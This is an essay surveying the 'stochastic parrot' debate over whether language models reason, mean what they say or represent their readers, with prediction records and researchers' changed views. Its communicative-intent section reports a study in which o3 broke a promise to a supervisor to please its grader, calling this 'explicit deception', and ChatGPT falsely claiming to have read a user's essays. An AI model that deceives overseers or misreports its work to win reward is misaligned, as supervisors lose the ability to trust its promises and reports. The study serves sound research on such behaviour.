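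Uneven performance shows that the mechanism behind a model's success may be narrower than the same success would indicate in a person, and that a user can't predict from one impressive answer whether the next will be sound. It doesn't prove, as is sometimes claimed, that the successes aren't real, since a brilliant logician may be hopeless at reading maps.

### Whether imitated reasoning is reasoning

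Some critics deny that performance, however good, amounts to reasoning. In *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) focus on abduction, the inference from an effect to its likely cause. Someone who comes home to a wet lawn, for example, may conclude that it has rained. They argue that a model can produce the same conclusion without drawing the inference, because people have written many sentences like it. On their account, a model names Neil Armstrong as the first person on the Moon because his name is the most common continuation, and a prompt to think step by step only makes it imitate how people set out their reasoning. They hold that it generates explanations without testing them against anything.

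Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, agree with much of this description but reject the conclusion. They accept that the parrot metaphor suited early models, and they think reasoning models are still brittle because they lack common sense and a connection to the world. But a reasoning model builds on its own text. It tries an approach, detects an error and starts again, and so obtains information it didn't have before. Kempt and Lavie define reasoning as an ability to solve problems or produce new information by one's own intellectual capacity. They argue that a system can have this ability purely as a behaviour, learned by imitating others who reason well. People do the same when they use a method successfully without understanding why it works.

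The two papers disagree about which simulated processes count as the real thing. A simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet, as Searle pointed out in 1980, but a simulated addition gives a real sum. Reasoning seems closer to addition, at least in mathematics, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who or what wrote it. The Armstrong example also explains too little, because it is a case of recall. No sentence about a new proof could be the most common continuation in text written before the proof existed. Floridi and colleagues describe models as driven solely by correlations in data, but this omits the training stage that rewards correct answers.

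Kempt and Lavie's definition has its own weakness, because it doesn't address whether the written steps help produce the answer. They cite a 2024 experiment by Jacob Pfau and colleagues in which meaningless filler tokens could replace the written reasoning on some tasks with the same result. On those tasks, the model needed the extra computation that the tokens allowed, but not the words. The steps of a checked proof, however, support its conclusion whatever happened inside the network, though they needn't record how the model found it.

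Another objection concerns people's understanding rather than the model's. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, propose that a proof must be something people can share, follow and learn from, and so deny that the AI results are proofs. They are right that mathematicians want more than certainty. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, expects mathematicians to need years to extract the ideas, though he meant the title as a joke against the parrot metaphor. But whether the model reasoned can't depend on whether we have understood its argument yet, because a clear explanation in 2030 would not change what the model did in 2026.

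### What people predicted

Several critics and forecasters made claims specific enough to check. In 2022 Yann LeCun said that no amount of text could teach a model that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table. That year Marcus listed five things that AI would not do by 2029, including turning arbitrary published proofs into computer-checkable form. The AI researcher Paul Christiano estimated the chance that an AI would win olympiad gold. In January 2023 the economist Bryan Caplan bet that no AI would earn A grades on at least five of six of his exams before 2029. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati argued in 2024 that language models can't plan or verify their own plans unaided. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, on what forecasters expected a week before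 the proof.

| Date | Who | Claim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Chollet | No existing machine-learning technique seems able to solve ARC | Held for about five years; the o3 preview, trained with newer techniques, scored 75.7% in December 2024 |
| July 2020 | Bender and Koller | "Three plus five equals" is beyond any model trained only to predict text | Wrong the same month, with GPT-3 |
| January 2022 | LeCun | Even a "GPT-5000" would not learn about the object on the table | Wrong by 2023, with GPT-4 |
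| February 2022 | Christiano | An 8% chance of olympiad gold by 2025 | Gold in July 2025 |
| 2022 | Marcus | No conversion of arbitrary published proofs into checkable form by 2029 | In serious doubt: by October 2026 AI had converted proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem and the classification of finite simple groups |
| January 2023 | Caplan | No A grades on five of six exams before 2029 | GPT-4 got an A on his test exam two months later |
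| February 2024 | Kambhampati | Language models can't plan unaided | o1-preview solved 97.8% of standard block-stacking problems that September, but 52.8% of a disguised version |
| 2024 | Marcus | Verifiable methods will help mathematics more than other fields | Right so far |
| November 2026 | Forecasters, quoted by Mowshowitz | The Riemann hypothesis will fall around 2035 | Proved a week later |

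A list like this favours failed predictions, because a prediction that models will keep making mistakes is never confirmed on a particular date. Kambhampati can also reply that o1 is a different kind of system from the ones he discussed. Still, the claims that failed fastest, by Bender and Koller and by LeCun, both held that a model could never answer a particular question because of what its training text lacked. In both cases, a larger model trained on more text soon answered the question.

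## Whether models have communicative intent or represent their reader

The 2021 passage claimed that a language model has no communicative intent and no model of the reader's state of mind. The results in mathematics are not evidence for or against either claim, since a proof's validity does not depend on what its author intended. Evidence about one claim bears on the other, because a writer who wants to change what someone believes usually needs some idea of what that person already believes.

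### Grice's account of meaning something

Most philosophical work on communicative intent starts from a 1957 article by Paul Grice. On his account, a speaker means something by an utterance if they intend it to have an effect on an audience, such as producing a belief, and intend the audience's recognition of this intention to help produce the effect. The second condition excludes one of his examples, in which someone leaves B's handkerchief at a murder scene to make the detective believe that B did it. That person hasn't *told* the detective anything, and the trick works only if the detective doesn't notice the intention. A witness who says "B did it", however, relies on the detective recognizing that the witness wants to inform him.

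To meet Grice's conditions, a machine would have to represent what its reader believes, aim to change those beliefs, and choose its words to do so. It would also have to rely on the reader recognising that aim.

Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, doubt that chatbots have communicative intentions. During post-training, a chatbot's replies are scored by a reward model, a program built from people's ratings. The scores are based on wording, so nothing guarantees that replies score higher for getting a particular point across. A reward model might simply give higher scores to replies that begin with "Yes". The scores also reflect what paid raters tended to prefer rather than what the current reader thinks. Finally, philosophers usually hold that an intention commits whoever has it to an outcome and so rules out some later choices, but it is unclear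 that a chatbot trained to maximise a score commits to anything.

These are good reasons not to assume that chatbots have communicative intentions. But they concern the training signal, and a network can learn things it isn't explicitly trained to learn. The point about commitment also has a partial counterexample. Claude 3.5 Haiku selected "rabbit" before writing a line of verse, and that choice shaped the words leading up to it, although this was a commitment to a word rather than to having an effect on anyone.

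### Meaning without a speaker

In Carnegie Council's *Linguistics, Automated Systems, & the Power of AI, with Emily M. Bender* (2024), Bender explains that listeners consider what they know about a speaker and what the speaker thinks they have in common, then work out what the speaker could have been trying to say with those words. With a chatbot, she argues, we imagine such a speaker too, and then have to remember that there is no mind there. The 2021 paper makes a stronger claim, quoted by Stone and Stojnić, that if one side of an exchange has no meaning, the reader's comprehension is "an illusion".

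Bender's description of listeners is plausible and helps explain the ELIZA effect, but the conclusion about illusion doesn't follow from it, as an example from Stone and Stojnić shows. A doctor means to remind her child about a school test but mistakenly sends the message, "Don't forget the test at 4pm," to a nurse, who carries out a medical test at four. The doctor didn't intend to tell the nurse anything, yet it would be odd to say the nurse only imagined that the message meant something. The words had a public meaning in English that didn't depend on what the doctor had in mind.

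Critics of chatbots need this public meaning too. In 2025 ChatGPT told the writer Amanda Guinzburg that it was reading her essays, "every word", when it had not retrieved them. Critics can call that sentence false only if it means something. In her interview with WHYY, Bender distinguishes conventional meaning from communicative intent, though she allows language models only "a shadow" of conventional meaning. She could consistently say that a chatbot's sentence has a meaning in English without the chatbot meaning anything by it.

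Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, defend the stronger view that the sentence itself has no meaning without intentions. If someone says "A bat is stuck in the window", only their intention determines whether they are talking about an animal or a piece of sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend this to all words, because any string of marks could belong to countless possible languages. The intentions need not be conscious. On their account, an implicit intention is a connection from an internal representation to behaviour, so that the speaker's thought explains what the speaker says.

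Under that definition, their second premise, that language models have no such intentions, is partly empirical, and some of their evidence for it is weak. They say that a model encodes "bat" as the same list of numbers in both senses. This is true of the input, but the attention layers then change those numbers according to the surrounding words. They also say that a model asked for directions to New York University has no memories of the place to consult, only statistics about tokens. But in the trace of the Dallas question, a representation of Texas helped to produce the answer "Austin", which is something more like a memory. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can reply that the numbers involved don't really represent Texas, but then their argument depends on the older dispute about grounding.

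Bender makes a separate argument about accountability. According to the 2021 paper, people read text as expressing the intent of someone who has "accountability for what is said", but no one has that accountability for a model's output. In the Carnegie Council interview, she proposes making companies liable for whatever their systems produce, including libel and dangerous medical information. A Canadian tribunal did something similar in 2024, when it ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares.

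This is a good reason to be wary of the text and a good argument for liability, but it is weak evidence about intent. A three-year-old who asks for juice means it, even though nobody holds three-year-olds accountable for what they say.

### Stories about false beliefs

Psychologists test whether children can represent another person's beliefs by telling them a story. In one example, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves the marble to a box. The psychologists then ask where Sally will look for the marble. A child who answers "in the basket" has distinguished Sally's belief from the marble's actual location.

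The training data of language models contained many versions of this story, so Michal Kosinski had a research assistant who didn't know his hypothesis write 40 new false-belief tasks. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do, according to the survey *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026). Tomer Ullman had shown in 2023 that such success could be fragile. In one familiar task, someone finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and believes it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so the person could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 still answered as if the person would trust the label, which suggests that it was following the usual plot.

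In 2024 James Strachan and colleagues gave GPT and Llama 2 models a wider set of tests and compared them with 1,907 people. GPT-4 matched or exceeded the human scores on false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection, but did badly at detecting faux pas, in which a speaker doesn't realise that a remark will hurt. Follow-up questions suggested that GPT-4 could infer what the speaker didn't know but tended not to commit to that conclusion. Llama 2 seemed to beat people on faux pas, largely because it tended to attribute ignorance to everyone. The faux pas scores therefore probably understated GPT-4's ability and overstated Llama 2's. Strachan's team also found that adults sometimes fail the altered stories, so failing one doesn't prove that a system lacks the concept of belief.

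Reasoning models are less fragile. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote new stories with seven kinds of alteration, two items of each kind. Claude scored 10 points out of 14 when it reasoned before answering and 7 when it didn't. The reasoning models still failed almost completely on two kinds. In one story, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves, and Lin moves it to a suitcase. Claude called this a "classic false belief task" and answered that Adu would look on the chest. De Haan and colleagues think the difference from the classic story is obvious only to someone who pictures the scene, presumably because a flower lying on top of a suitcase is in plain view. Two items per kind are very few, and the researchers didn't report how people did on the new stories. But Claude's answer is a good example of relying on a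 familiar pattern, because it named the test and missed the change.

The scores can't show how a model arrives at the right answers. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, looked inside two models, mainly a Qwen model from 2024. They used three kinds of problem with the same structure:

- Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives away, and then its owner moves it to Juniper Lane. Where will she look for it?
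- A photographer takes a picture of the truck before it moves. Where does the picture show it?
- A program copies a list and then changes the original. What does the copy contain?

Sahin and colleagues copied the output of each attention head, a component of an attention layer, from one prompt into another. Some heads in the middle layers affected whether the model treated a record as out of date, and a mostly different set in later layers retrieved the old or the new location. Largely the same heads did this for beliefs, photographs and code. The researchers then added the "out of date" signal to 22 of the middle heads while the model processed stories about Alice. A signal from the photograph problems shifted the model's answer slightly more than one from the belief stories, and a signal from code shifted it about three-quarters as much.

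A memorised story about Sally can't explain why a signal from Python code changes where the model says Alice will look. The model used a general method, but the method isn't specific to minds, because it treats Alice's belief like an old photograph. People seem to differ from the model, since one region of the human brain responds more to false beliefs than to false photographs. Sahin and colleagues don't rule out additional circuits for beliefs, and they tested only simple stories with two possible locations.

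Models have done worse in more complicated situations. Sahin and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Melanie Sclar and others in which GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 9% on stories that a program had selected for their difficulty. They also cite 2026 results on Decrypto, a game in which players give clues that their teammates should understand and their opponents shouldn't. The language models tested did worse than people and worse than simple programs that compare word meanings. Decrypto is closer to the 2021 claim than the Sally's marble test is, because the claim was about the person reading the text, not a character in a story.

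### Representing the person who will read the answer

Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, tested directly whether models represent the user. Someone who shares a poem with a chatbot may want it to recognise the achievement or to evaluate the poem. Kwon trained a linear probe to detect which of these the sender of a message wanted. The probe worked in six models from four families, and also in versions that had only been pretrained. Three of the six models did not use this information by default. The claim that a language model has no model of the reader is therefore wrong, at least in the sense of decodable information, even for the kind of model that the 2021 paper described. A full model of the reader would also represent what they know and believe.

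The best evidence that such a representation can control behaviour comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether OpenAI's o3 was trying to please the grader, the automated process that scores its output. The study used versions of the model saved early and late in a run of reinforcement learning without safety training. The researchers trained copies of each version on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts, so that the copies came to treat the contents as fact. They chose this method over stating the grader's wishes in a prompt because the model might have recognised such a prompt as a test.

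One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, while another learned that the grader rewards honesty and leadership wants the task finished. The conflict between the two preferences matters because a model that learned only what the grader likes might reasonably infer that everyone else likes it too. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool on a coding task that it couldn't complete without that tool.

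| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Højmark and colleagues found a similar pattern with harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. When the invented documents described a conflict between the grader and either users, leadership or European law, later versions followed the grader more often on average. When the conflict was between two of the others, the results changed little during training, so it is unlikely that later versions were simply better at absorbing the documents. The trend was clear on two of the four main coding tests and mixed on the other two, and the study did not measure how often a finished chatbot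 behaves this way.

In one transcript, a late version of the model writes that it will promise not to use the tool and then use it, which it calls "explicit deception". The researchers picked that transcript for its clarity, and a model's account of its own reasoning can be false, as Claude's was when it described carrying the 1. The difference between 87% and 9% shows that what the model had learned about its grader affected what it did, and this evidence doesn't rely on the model's account of its reasoning.

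This falls short of communicative intent in Grice's sense. A grader may be a program with no beliefs to change, and a model aiming for a high score gains nothing if the grader recognises that aim. Its behaviour is more like planting the handkerchief than telling the detective. The false promise comes closer to communicative intent, since a promise works only if the supervisor takes it as one. But the task required every copy to make the promise, so the experiment doesn't show that the model chose those words for their effect on the supervisor.

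### Actors, libraries and language users

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) explains a model's apparent intentions as performance. A pretrained model has learned from novels, interviews and screenplays how different kinds of characters talk, and it continues a conversation in whatever role the text so far suggests. On this view, which the paper calls "role-play all the way down", the character may want to deceive or to survive, but the model has no wants of its own.

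Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A chatbot says it has thought of an object, answers the questions and finally names a plausible one. If the user has it generate the last answer again, it may name a different object that also fits every earlier answer, because it had never settled on one. The example is persuasive for the models of 2023, but they note that a model could write the object down in a hidden monologue, which reasoning models can now do routinely. Their paper is about models before reinforcement learning, and it calls the effect of such training on the role-play account unclear. The o3 results add to that doubt, because the tendency to side with the grader grew with training and appeared across tasks with very different prompts.

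Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, first defend the comparison of language models to libraries, in which a model's words get their meaning from what people wrote. They argue that even new sentences can inherit meaning this way if the model's output is intelligible because its training text was.

Lederman and Mahowald then raise a problem for their own defence. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a new name for that person and state true facts under the new name. It described "Marion Starlight", who helped to lead the French Revolution and was executed in the reaction that ended the Terror. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but presumably nobody had used it for him before, so it can't have inherited that reference from earlier uses. The simplest explanation is that the model intended the name to stand for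 Robespierre. According to interpretationism, a theory in the philosophy of mind, a system has beliefs and intentions if and only if attributing them explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald don't claim that the theory is true, but they argue that anyone who gives it some credence should become more confident that language models have intentions.

The o3 study gives interpretationists better evidence than Marion Starlight does. A good explanation in terms of beliefs should predict what happens when a belief changes. Højmark and colleagues changed a belief and observed the predicted behaviour.

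Others see less need for caution. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue in *Going Whole Hog* (2025) that advanced language models are full cognitive agents with beliefs, desires and intentions. They start from what the models evidently do, such as answering questions, and argue that having one such ability implies having others. A critic can reject this starting point by denying that the model is really answering. Lupyan (2025) argues in *Large language models have learned to use language* that use is what counts, and compares sceptics to people who see bears light fires and insist that the fire can't be real. But his list of what language users do includes communicating goals and persuading others to act in one's interests. Fluent conversation can't settle whether a language model has goals or interests of its own, which is the point in dispute.

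### What training and agency have added

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) argued that language models lack communicative intent because their training never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Post-training weakens that premise, because people's reactions to a model's replies now shape its training. Lupyan notes that pretrained models are poor conversationalists and that the public took little interest in GPT-3 until OpenAI turned it into ChatGPT. But training on approval can teach a model to please people without informing them, as when ChatGPT praised essays it hadn't opened.

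Agents pursue a task over many steps. An agent that has to arrange a meeting by email must get another person to believe something and act on it, and it can try different words if the first message fails. Stone and Stojnić reply that extra instructions and written reasoning only constrain a system that still maximises its reward. That reply seems too quick, because if an agent keeps track of what its correspondent has misunderstood and rewrites its message until the misunderstanding is gone, it does much of what Grice described, however it came to do so. The goal usually comes from the user, but an employee who writes a letter on a manager's instructions also has communicative intentions.

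None of the experiments described here tested the rest of Grice's account, but researchers could do so with Højmark and colleagues' method. They could teach one copy of a model that its readers notice hints and another that its readers miss them, then see whether the second copy states its point outright. If it did, the model would be choosing words according to whether the reader will recognise what it is trying to convey.

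No experiment can decide whether an internal state that plays this role *is* an intention. An interpretationist would say it is, while someone who thinks that intending requires consciousness, or having something at stake, could accept the same result and disagree. Bender's case for accountability doesn't depend on who is right. Shanahan and colleagues imagine an agent that has access to email and bank accounts and tricks a user into sending money. The user loses the same amount whether the agent intended the trick or was only playing the part of a swindler, and a person or a company will have to repay it.

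## Who changed their mind, and on what evidence

Since 2020 many researchers have said that language models surprised them, but a researcher can be surprised without changing their mind about whether the models understand. A physicist can decide that a chatbot is useful without deciding whether it understands physics, and someone can expect machines to overtake people sooner without revising their view of today's models. A fair record relies on a person's own words from before and after, along with the evidence they named, rather than on changes that others inferred from a headline or a new job. Most of the changes that meet this standard are about what models can do, and few are about whether they understand.

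### The field in 2022

The best measure of researchers' opinions is a survey from May and June 2022, two years after GPT-3 and a few months before ChatGPT. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) reported it in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* Julian Michael had written the long reply to the octopus paper two years earlier. The survey presented about 30 contested statements to researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that tries to make computers handle human language. Respondents rated their agreement on a four-point scale with no neutral option, then predicted how many of their colleagues would agree. The results cover 327 people who had each co-written at least two papers for the field's main association in the previous three years, about 5% of everyone who qualified.

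One survey statement was that some model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, "understand natural language in some non-trivial sense". Of those who took a side, 51% agreed, and respondents had predicted 49% on average. Bender and Koller had claimed nearly the opposite, so researchers were evenly divided over the octopus argument and knew it. The statement was about what some model could do in principle, so the answers don't show whether respondents thought GPT-3 understood language. Michael and colleagues also left "understand" undefined and told respondents to use it as they thought the field should. Many said this made the questions harder, but only 3–5% called any of them ill-posed.

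Agreement rose to 67% for a model that also learns from images or sensors, so the restriction to text seems to have been the obstacle for about one respondent in six. Only 36% agreed that text-only tests can measure understanding. Roughly 15% or more must therefore have thought that a text-only model could understand language but that no text-only test could measure this, so a high score on such a test could not have settled the question for them.

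Respondents misjudged their colleagues' views most on scaling. They guessed that 47% would agree that bigger versions of existing techniques could solve any important practical problem in the field, but only 17% did. Researchers who argued against that view were often opposing a position that few of their colleagues held.

Men were more likely than women to agree that a text-only model could understand language (58% to 37%), and respondents in the United States were more likely to agree than those in Europe (61% to 31%). Americans made up 58% of respondents but only 35% of the association's members. Overall agreement was 51%, so agreement outside the United States must have been about 37%. Weighting Americans at their 35% share of the membership would lower overall agreement to about 46%, still close to an even split.

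Nobody seems to have since published a survey of the same population on the same statement, so it is unclear how far opinion has moved. The nearest comparison is a survey of 475 people for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, published in March 2025, in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. The question was different, the group was broader, and the survey came before the advances of 2026. Kostikova, Wang and colleagues found in *LLLMs* that research on the limitations of language models grew rapidly between 2022 and early 2025, but the number of papers is a poor measure of opinion because people also study the failures of systems that impress them.

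### Researchers' memories of GPT-3 and ChatGPT

In 2025 Quanta Magazine published an oral history of natural language processing (NLP) based on interviews with 19 current and former NLP researchers. Christopher Potts, who chairs Stanford's linguistics department, described the clearest reversal. When his group got early access to GPT-3, he planned to expose it as "a party trick" by asking it logic questions. He expected it to fail them, which would show that it had only memorised the things that impressed his colleagues. After several attempts he had to admit to the group that it was "definitely much more than a party trick".

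Potts's account carries some weight because he was looking for failures and had decided in advance what a failure would mean. He gave up the claim that GPT-3 only memorised, but in 2021 he and his colleagues still treated it as an open question whether such models could understand language.

Christopher Callison-Burch, of the University of Pennsylvania, tried GPT-3 on the subjects of his former students' dissertations. He realised that he could probably reproduce in a month what had taken a student five years, and he describes this as a "career-existential crisis". He changed his mind about what the technology could do and what work that left for researchers like him.

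Ray Mooney, of the University of Texas at Austin, and Tal Linzen, of New York University and Google, both revised their view of how well language models work. Mooney saw no immediate breakthrough in 2017 when Google researchers introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. He still thinks it is conceptually the wrong model for language, but says he hadn't realised that such a model could do amazing things after training on a lot of data. Linzen says he would never have expected a typed instruction to be enough to get a model to do what the user asks.

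Other recollections are harder to classify. Liam Dugan, then a doctoral student, read the 2022 survey on his phone at a conference and saw that one camp believed scaling would lead to general intelligence. He brushed them off as crazy, "and then ChatGPT comes out". He clearly means that the release unsettled him, but he doesn't say what he came to believe, so counting him as a convert would be a guess.

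Several people in the dispute did not change their minds. Anna Rogers, of the IT University of Copenhagen, says she isn't worried about her field because she doesn't think anyone has solved language. She also denies that large models were a paradigm shift, arguing that the idea of learning from a mass of text and applying the result elsewhere goes back to about 2013. Bender describes an enormous shift toward chatbots and believes it is "a dead end".

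GPT-3 excited Yejin Choi, of Stanford, because about two-thirds of its common-sense knowledge was good, whereas GPT-2's had been close to worthless. In late 2023 she showed that the latest GPT models became very bad at multiplication when the numbers had three or four digits, and she spent 2024 mainly studying what models can and can't do. She does not say that her opinion of the models fell, though this later work could suggest it. She thought that hype was bad for science, and she was surprised when some people reacted to her results as if she had "hurt their baby".

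### Hofstadter, Hinton, Ng and Chollet

Douglas Hofstadter, who named the ELIZA effect, changed his mind more dramatically than most. In a June 2022 essay for *The Economist*, before he changed his mind, he described asking GPT-3 nonsense questions, such as when the Golden Gate Bridge was transported across Egypt for the second time. GPT-3 answered October 2016. Hofstadter concluded that it didn't understand what it was saying and was unaware that it didn't.

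A year later he told a podcast interviewer that some of his core beliefs were collapsing. He cited a series of supposedly distant goals that machines had reached, from chess and Go to translation and good answers to difficult questions, rather than any single test. He was also surprised that deep thinking could come out of a network in which signals travel in only one direction, because in his books the self arises from loops. (When a model writes, each word it produces becomes part of its next input, which is a kind of loop.) In July 2023, however, he published an essay in *The Atlantic* objecting to a piece GPT-4 had written in his voice, which he found hollow. He had changed his mind about how close machines were to thought but didn't accept that GPT-4 wrote as a person does.

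In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, changed his mind about how soon machines would be smarter than people and how they compare with brains. When he left Google that May, he said that he had expected such machines to be 30 to 50 years away or more and no longer thought so. He pointed out that the human brain has about 100 trillion connections while the largest language models had a trillion at most, yet GPT-4 knew far more than any one person. He inferred that the networks might have a better learning method than the brain. He is often listed as a convert in the dispute over understanding, but he had argued since the 1980s that neural networks can learn what words mean.

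Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep-learning group, changed his position on whether AI systems understand anything. In August 2023 he wrote in his newsletter that he had avoided the question because there was no scientific test for understanding, but that he was now comfortable saying language models understand the world to some extent. He gave Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board as a compelling reason. He is unusual in having cited research on what happens inside a network.

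François Chollet changed his mind because of results on ARC, a benchmark of puzzles he had designed himself. In June 2024 he was still arguing that language models retrieve and recombine memorised patterns and can't adapt to genuinely new tasks. When o3 did well on ARC that December, he called it a surprising and important advance, said the model could adapt to new tasks, and told people to update their intuitions about what AI could do. He added that o3 was not generally intelligent, because it still failed some very easy puzzles.

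Chollet also suggested that o3 searched through many possible lines of reasoning, which would make it a different kind of system from the ones he had criticised. OpenAI staff described it as a language model with more reinforcement learning. If they are right, o3 was a counterexample to his earlier claim about language models, whereas on his account the claim could still hold for models without such a search. He had said beforehand what his test was for, and he accepted the result within hours.

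### Physicists and mathematicians in 2026

The Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* describes two theoretical physicists who changed their minds. Alex Lupsasca had used only the free version of ChatGPT and thought it was good mainly for proofreading grant proposals. Then he gave a paid version an equation about magnetic fields around pulsars. It found the solution in 11 minutes, using a formula from an obscure Norwegian journal of the 1950s, though its answer contained a typing error. A newer version took less than half an hour to reproduce his work on the symmetries of black holes, which he had counted among his "coolest calculations". He became a committed enthusiast and joined OpenAI in October 2025.

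A defender of the parrot view could attribute the pulsar result to exceptionally good retrieval. The black-hole result is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Lupsasca had published his calculation about two months earlier and the model may have had access to it.

Andrew Strominger, Lupsasca's mentor at Harvard, had been unimpressed by ChatGPT because its clever-sounding answers proved unsound when he examined them, and he told Lupsasca that physics needed him more than Silicon Valley did. In early 2026 he accepted an invitation to test OpenAI's systems on a problem with no published answer. It concerned gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists use quantities called amplitudes to calculate how likely each outcome of a particle collision is, and many had presumed that amplitudes of a certain kind were always zero. Strominger and two colleagues thought otherwise.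 They had an extremely complicated expression for these amplitudes but couldn't simplify it, and an earlier version of ChatGPT had "just fumbled" when they asked it.

This time the public version proposed an answer, and an internal OpenAI model proved it after running for 12 hours. The physicists then spent a week working through the solution and checking it by hand. Strominger called the result incredible and said that for a moment he felt he was working with a creative person, though he added, "that's all psychological". He changed his mind about the model's usefulness and perhaps its creativity, but he does not say that it understands gluons.

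Mathematicians had more to react to after October 2026, but it is again easier to find some who were surprised than some who said they had changed their minds. Dana Moshkovitz and Scott Aaronson, for example, were judging particular proofs, and neither withdrew an earlier view about what language models are.

### Bender and Gebru

Bender's position has changed little since the octopus paper of 2020. In a November 2024 lecture at Harvey Mudd College, reported in The Student Life, she rejected the idea that looking up relevant documents first makes a model reliable, saying that "paper mache of good data is still paper mache". In *Media*, Bender lists a March 2026 article with the sociologist Alex Hanna whose Italian title means "Statistical imitation: why ChatGPT seems intelligent without really being so". In August, Bender (2026) announced a newsletter piece on leaving an "untenable, uncomfortable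 middle ground" for firm resistance to "AI". She puts "AI" in quotation marks because she holds that the term refers to no coherent set of technologies.

She has conceded some details, such as how much a learner could gain from limited contact with the world and which systems the parrot metaphor covers. Her main claim hasn't changed because it rests on a definition of meaning that better model output can't refute, though such output could still refute the predictions she attached to it.

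Timnit Gebru's objection has always been partly about how fluent text affects readers. In an early interview with The Markup, she discussed a Palestinian man who had posted "good morning" on Facebook. The site's software translated this as "attack them", and the police arrested him. The translation read so smoothly that it gave no sign of a mistake. In October 2026, after winning a Right Livelihood Award, she told Democracy Now! in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026) that technology leaders market "faulty, unreliable systems" as superintelligent to avoid regulation.

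The results that persuaded others may do little to persuade Timnit Gebru because she distrusts the field that produces them. In *Timnit Gebru*, an interview by Satyanarayana (2026), she called AI research "corporate-driven and sloppy" and said that researchers ignore basic practices, such as keeping training data out of tests. Her criticism is a good reason to doubt many benchmark scores, but it doesn't apply to a proof of a theorem that nobody had proved before.

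In November, Gebru told the podcast host Duran that "magical machine gods don't exist" (*The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, 2026). She attributed talk of superintelligence to the companies' planned share offerings and the defence contracts they want. These statements are about the industry and its forecasts, and someone could agree with all of them and still think that a language model represents the meaning of a sentence. They show that Gebru's opposition is as strong as ever, but not what she now thinks about whether models represent meaning.

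### Marcus, LeCun and Melanie Mitchell

Gary Marcus has revised his estimate of what an AI system can achieve, but he has not conceded that a language model alone understands anything. In August 2020 he and Ernest Davis published an essay headlined with the claim that GPT-3 had no idea what it was talking about. In November 2026 he called the proof of the Riemann hypothesis amazing, but he gives AI only part of the credit and treats the result as support for his old view that neural networks need help from systems with explicit rules.

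Yann LeCun's prediction about the object on the pushed table failed within about a year, but he kept his general view that language models are useful without being a route to human-level intelligence. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that builds the kind of world model he recommends.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who studied under Hofstadter, has never fully belonged to either camp. In 2023 she and David Krakauer argued that science may need to recognise several distinct modes of understanding. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she describes AI as "alien intelligence" that works through non-human mechanisms, and says that we lack adequate methods for measuring it. She proposes borrowing methods from psychologists who study babies and animals. As a warning, the episode discusses a horse of the early 1900s that seemed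 to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioners' unconscious movements. Mitchell has not reversed her position. Even after AI's mathematical breakthroughs, her main complaint was still that people infer too much from an answer when they don't know how the system produced it.

### Giving up the metaphor but not the criticism

The artist and writer Eryk Salvaggio wrote in 2026 that he was "stepping back from the stochastic parrot frame". He explains in *On Flocks*, a post in his newsletter Cybernetic Forests, that he meant this only for agent systems, in which several models work together and check one another, and that he does not disagree with the original metaphor. When he defended the phrase to a room of agent designers in San Francisco, he found that listeners often stop listening once they hear it. He also worried that he was misrepresenting Bender. Neither reason involves a new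 ability of the models.

Salvaggio (2026) returned to the 2021 passage in October for a close reading in *🎯🦜*, so he had hardly abandoned it. He has one small disagreement with it, over the phrase "without any reference to meaning", because in some fields "meaning" includes what the models work with. He argues that the serious criticisms of language models, such as hidden labour, waste and lack of accountability, never depended on the models being useless.

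Another of his reasons was an essay by Margaret Mitchell, a co-author of the parrot paper. Its headline denied that AI is a stochastic parrot. Cybernetic Forests recommends the essay as saying more than its headline and does not treat it as a break with the paper, though the headline alone could suggest one. An earlier profile, TIME's *Margaret Mitchell*, describes her as thinking that AI is less powerful than many people claim.

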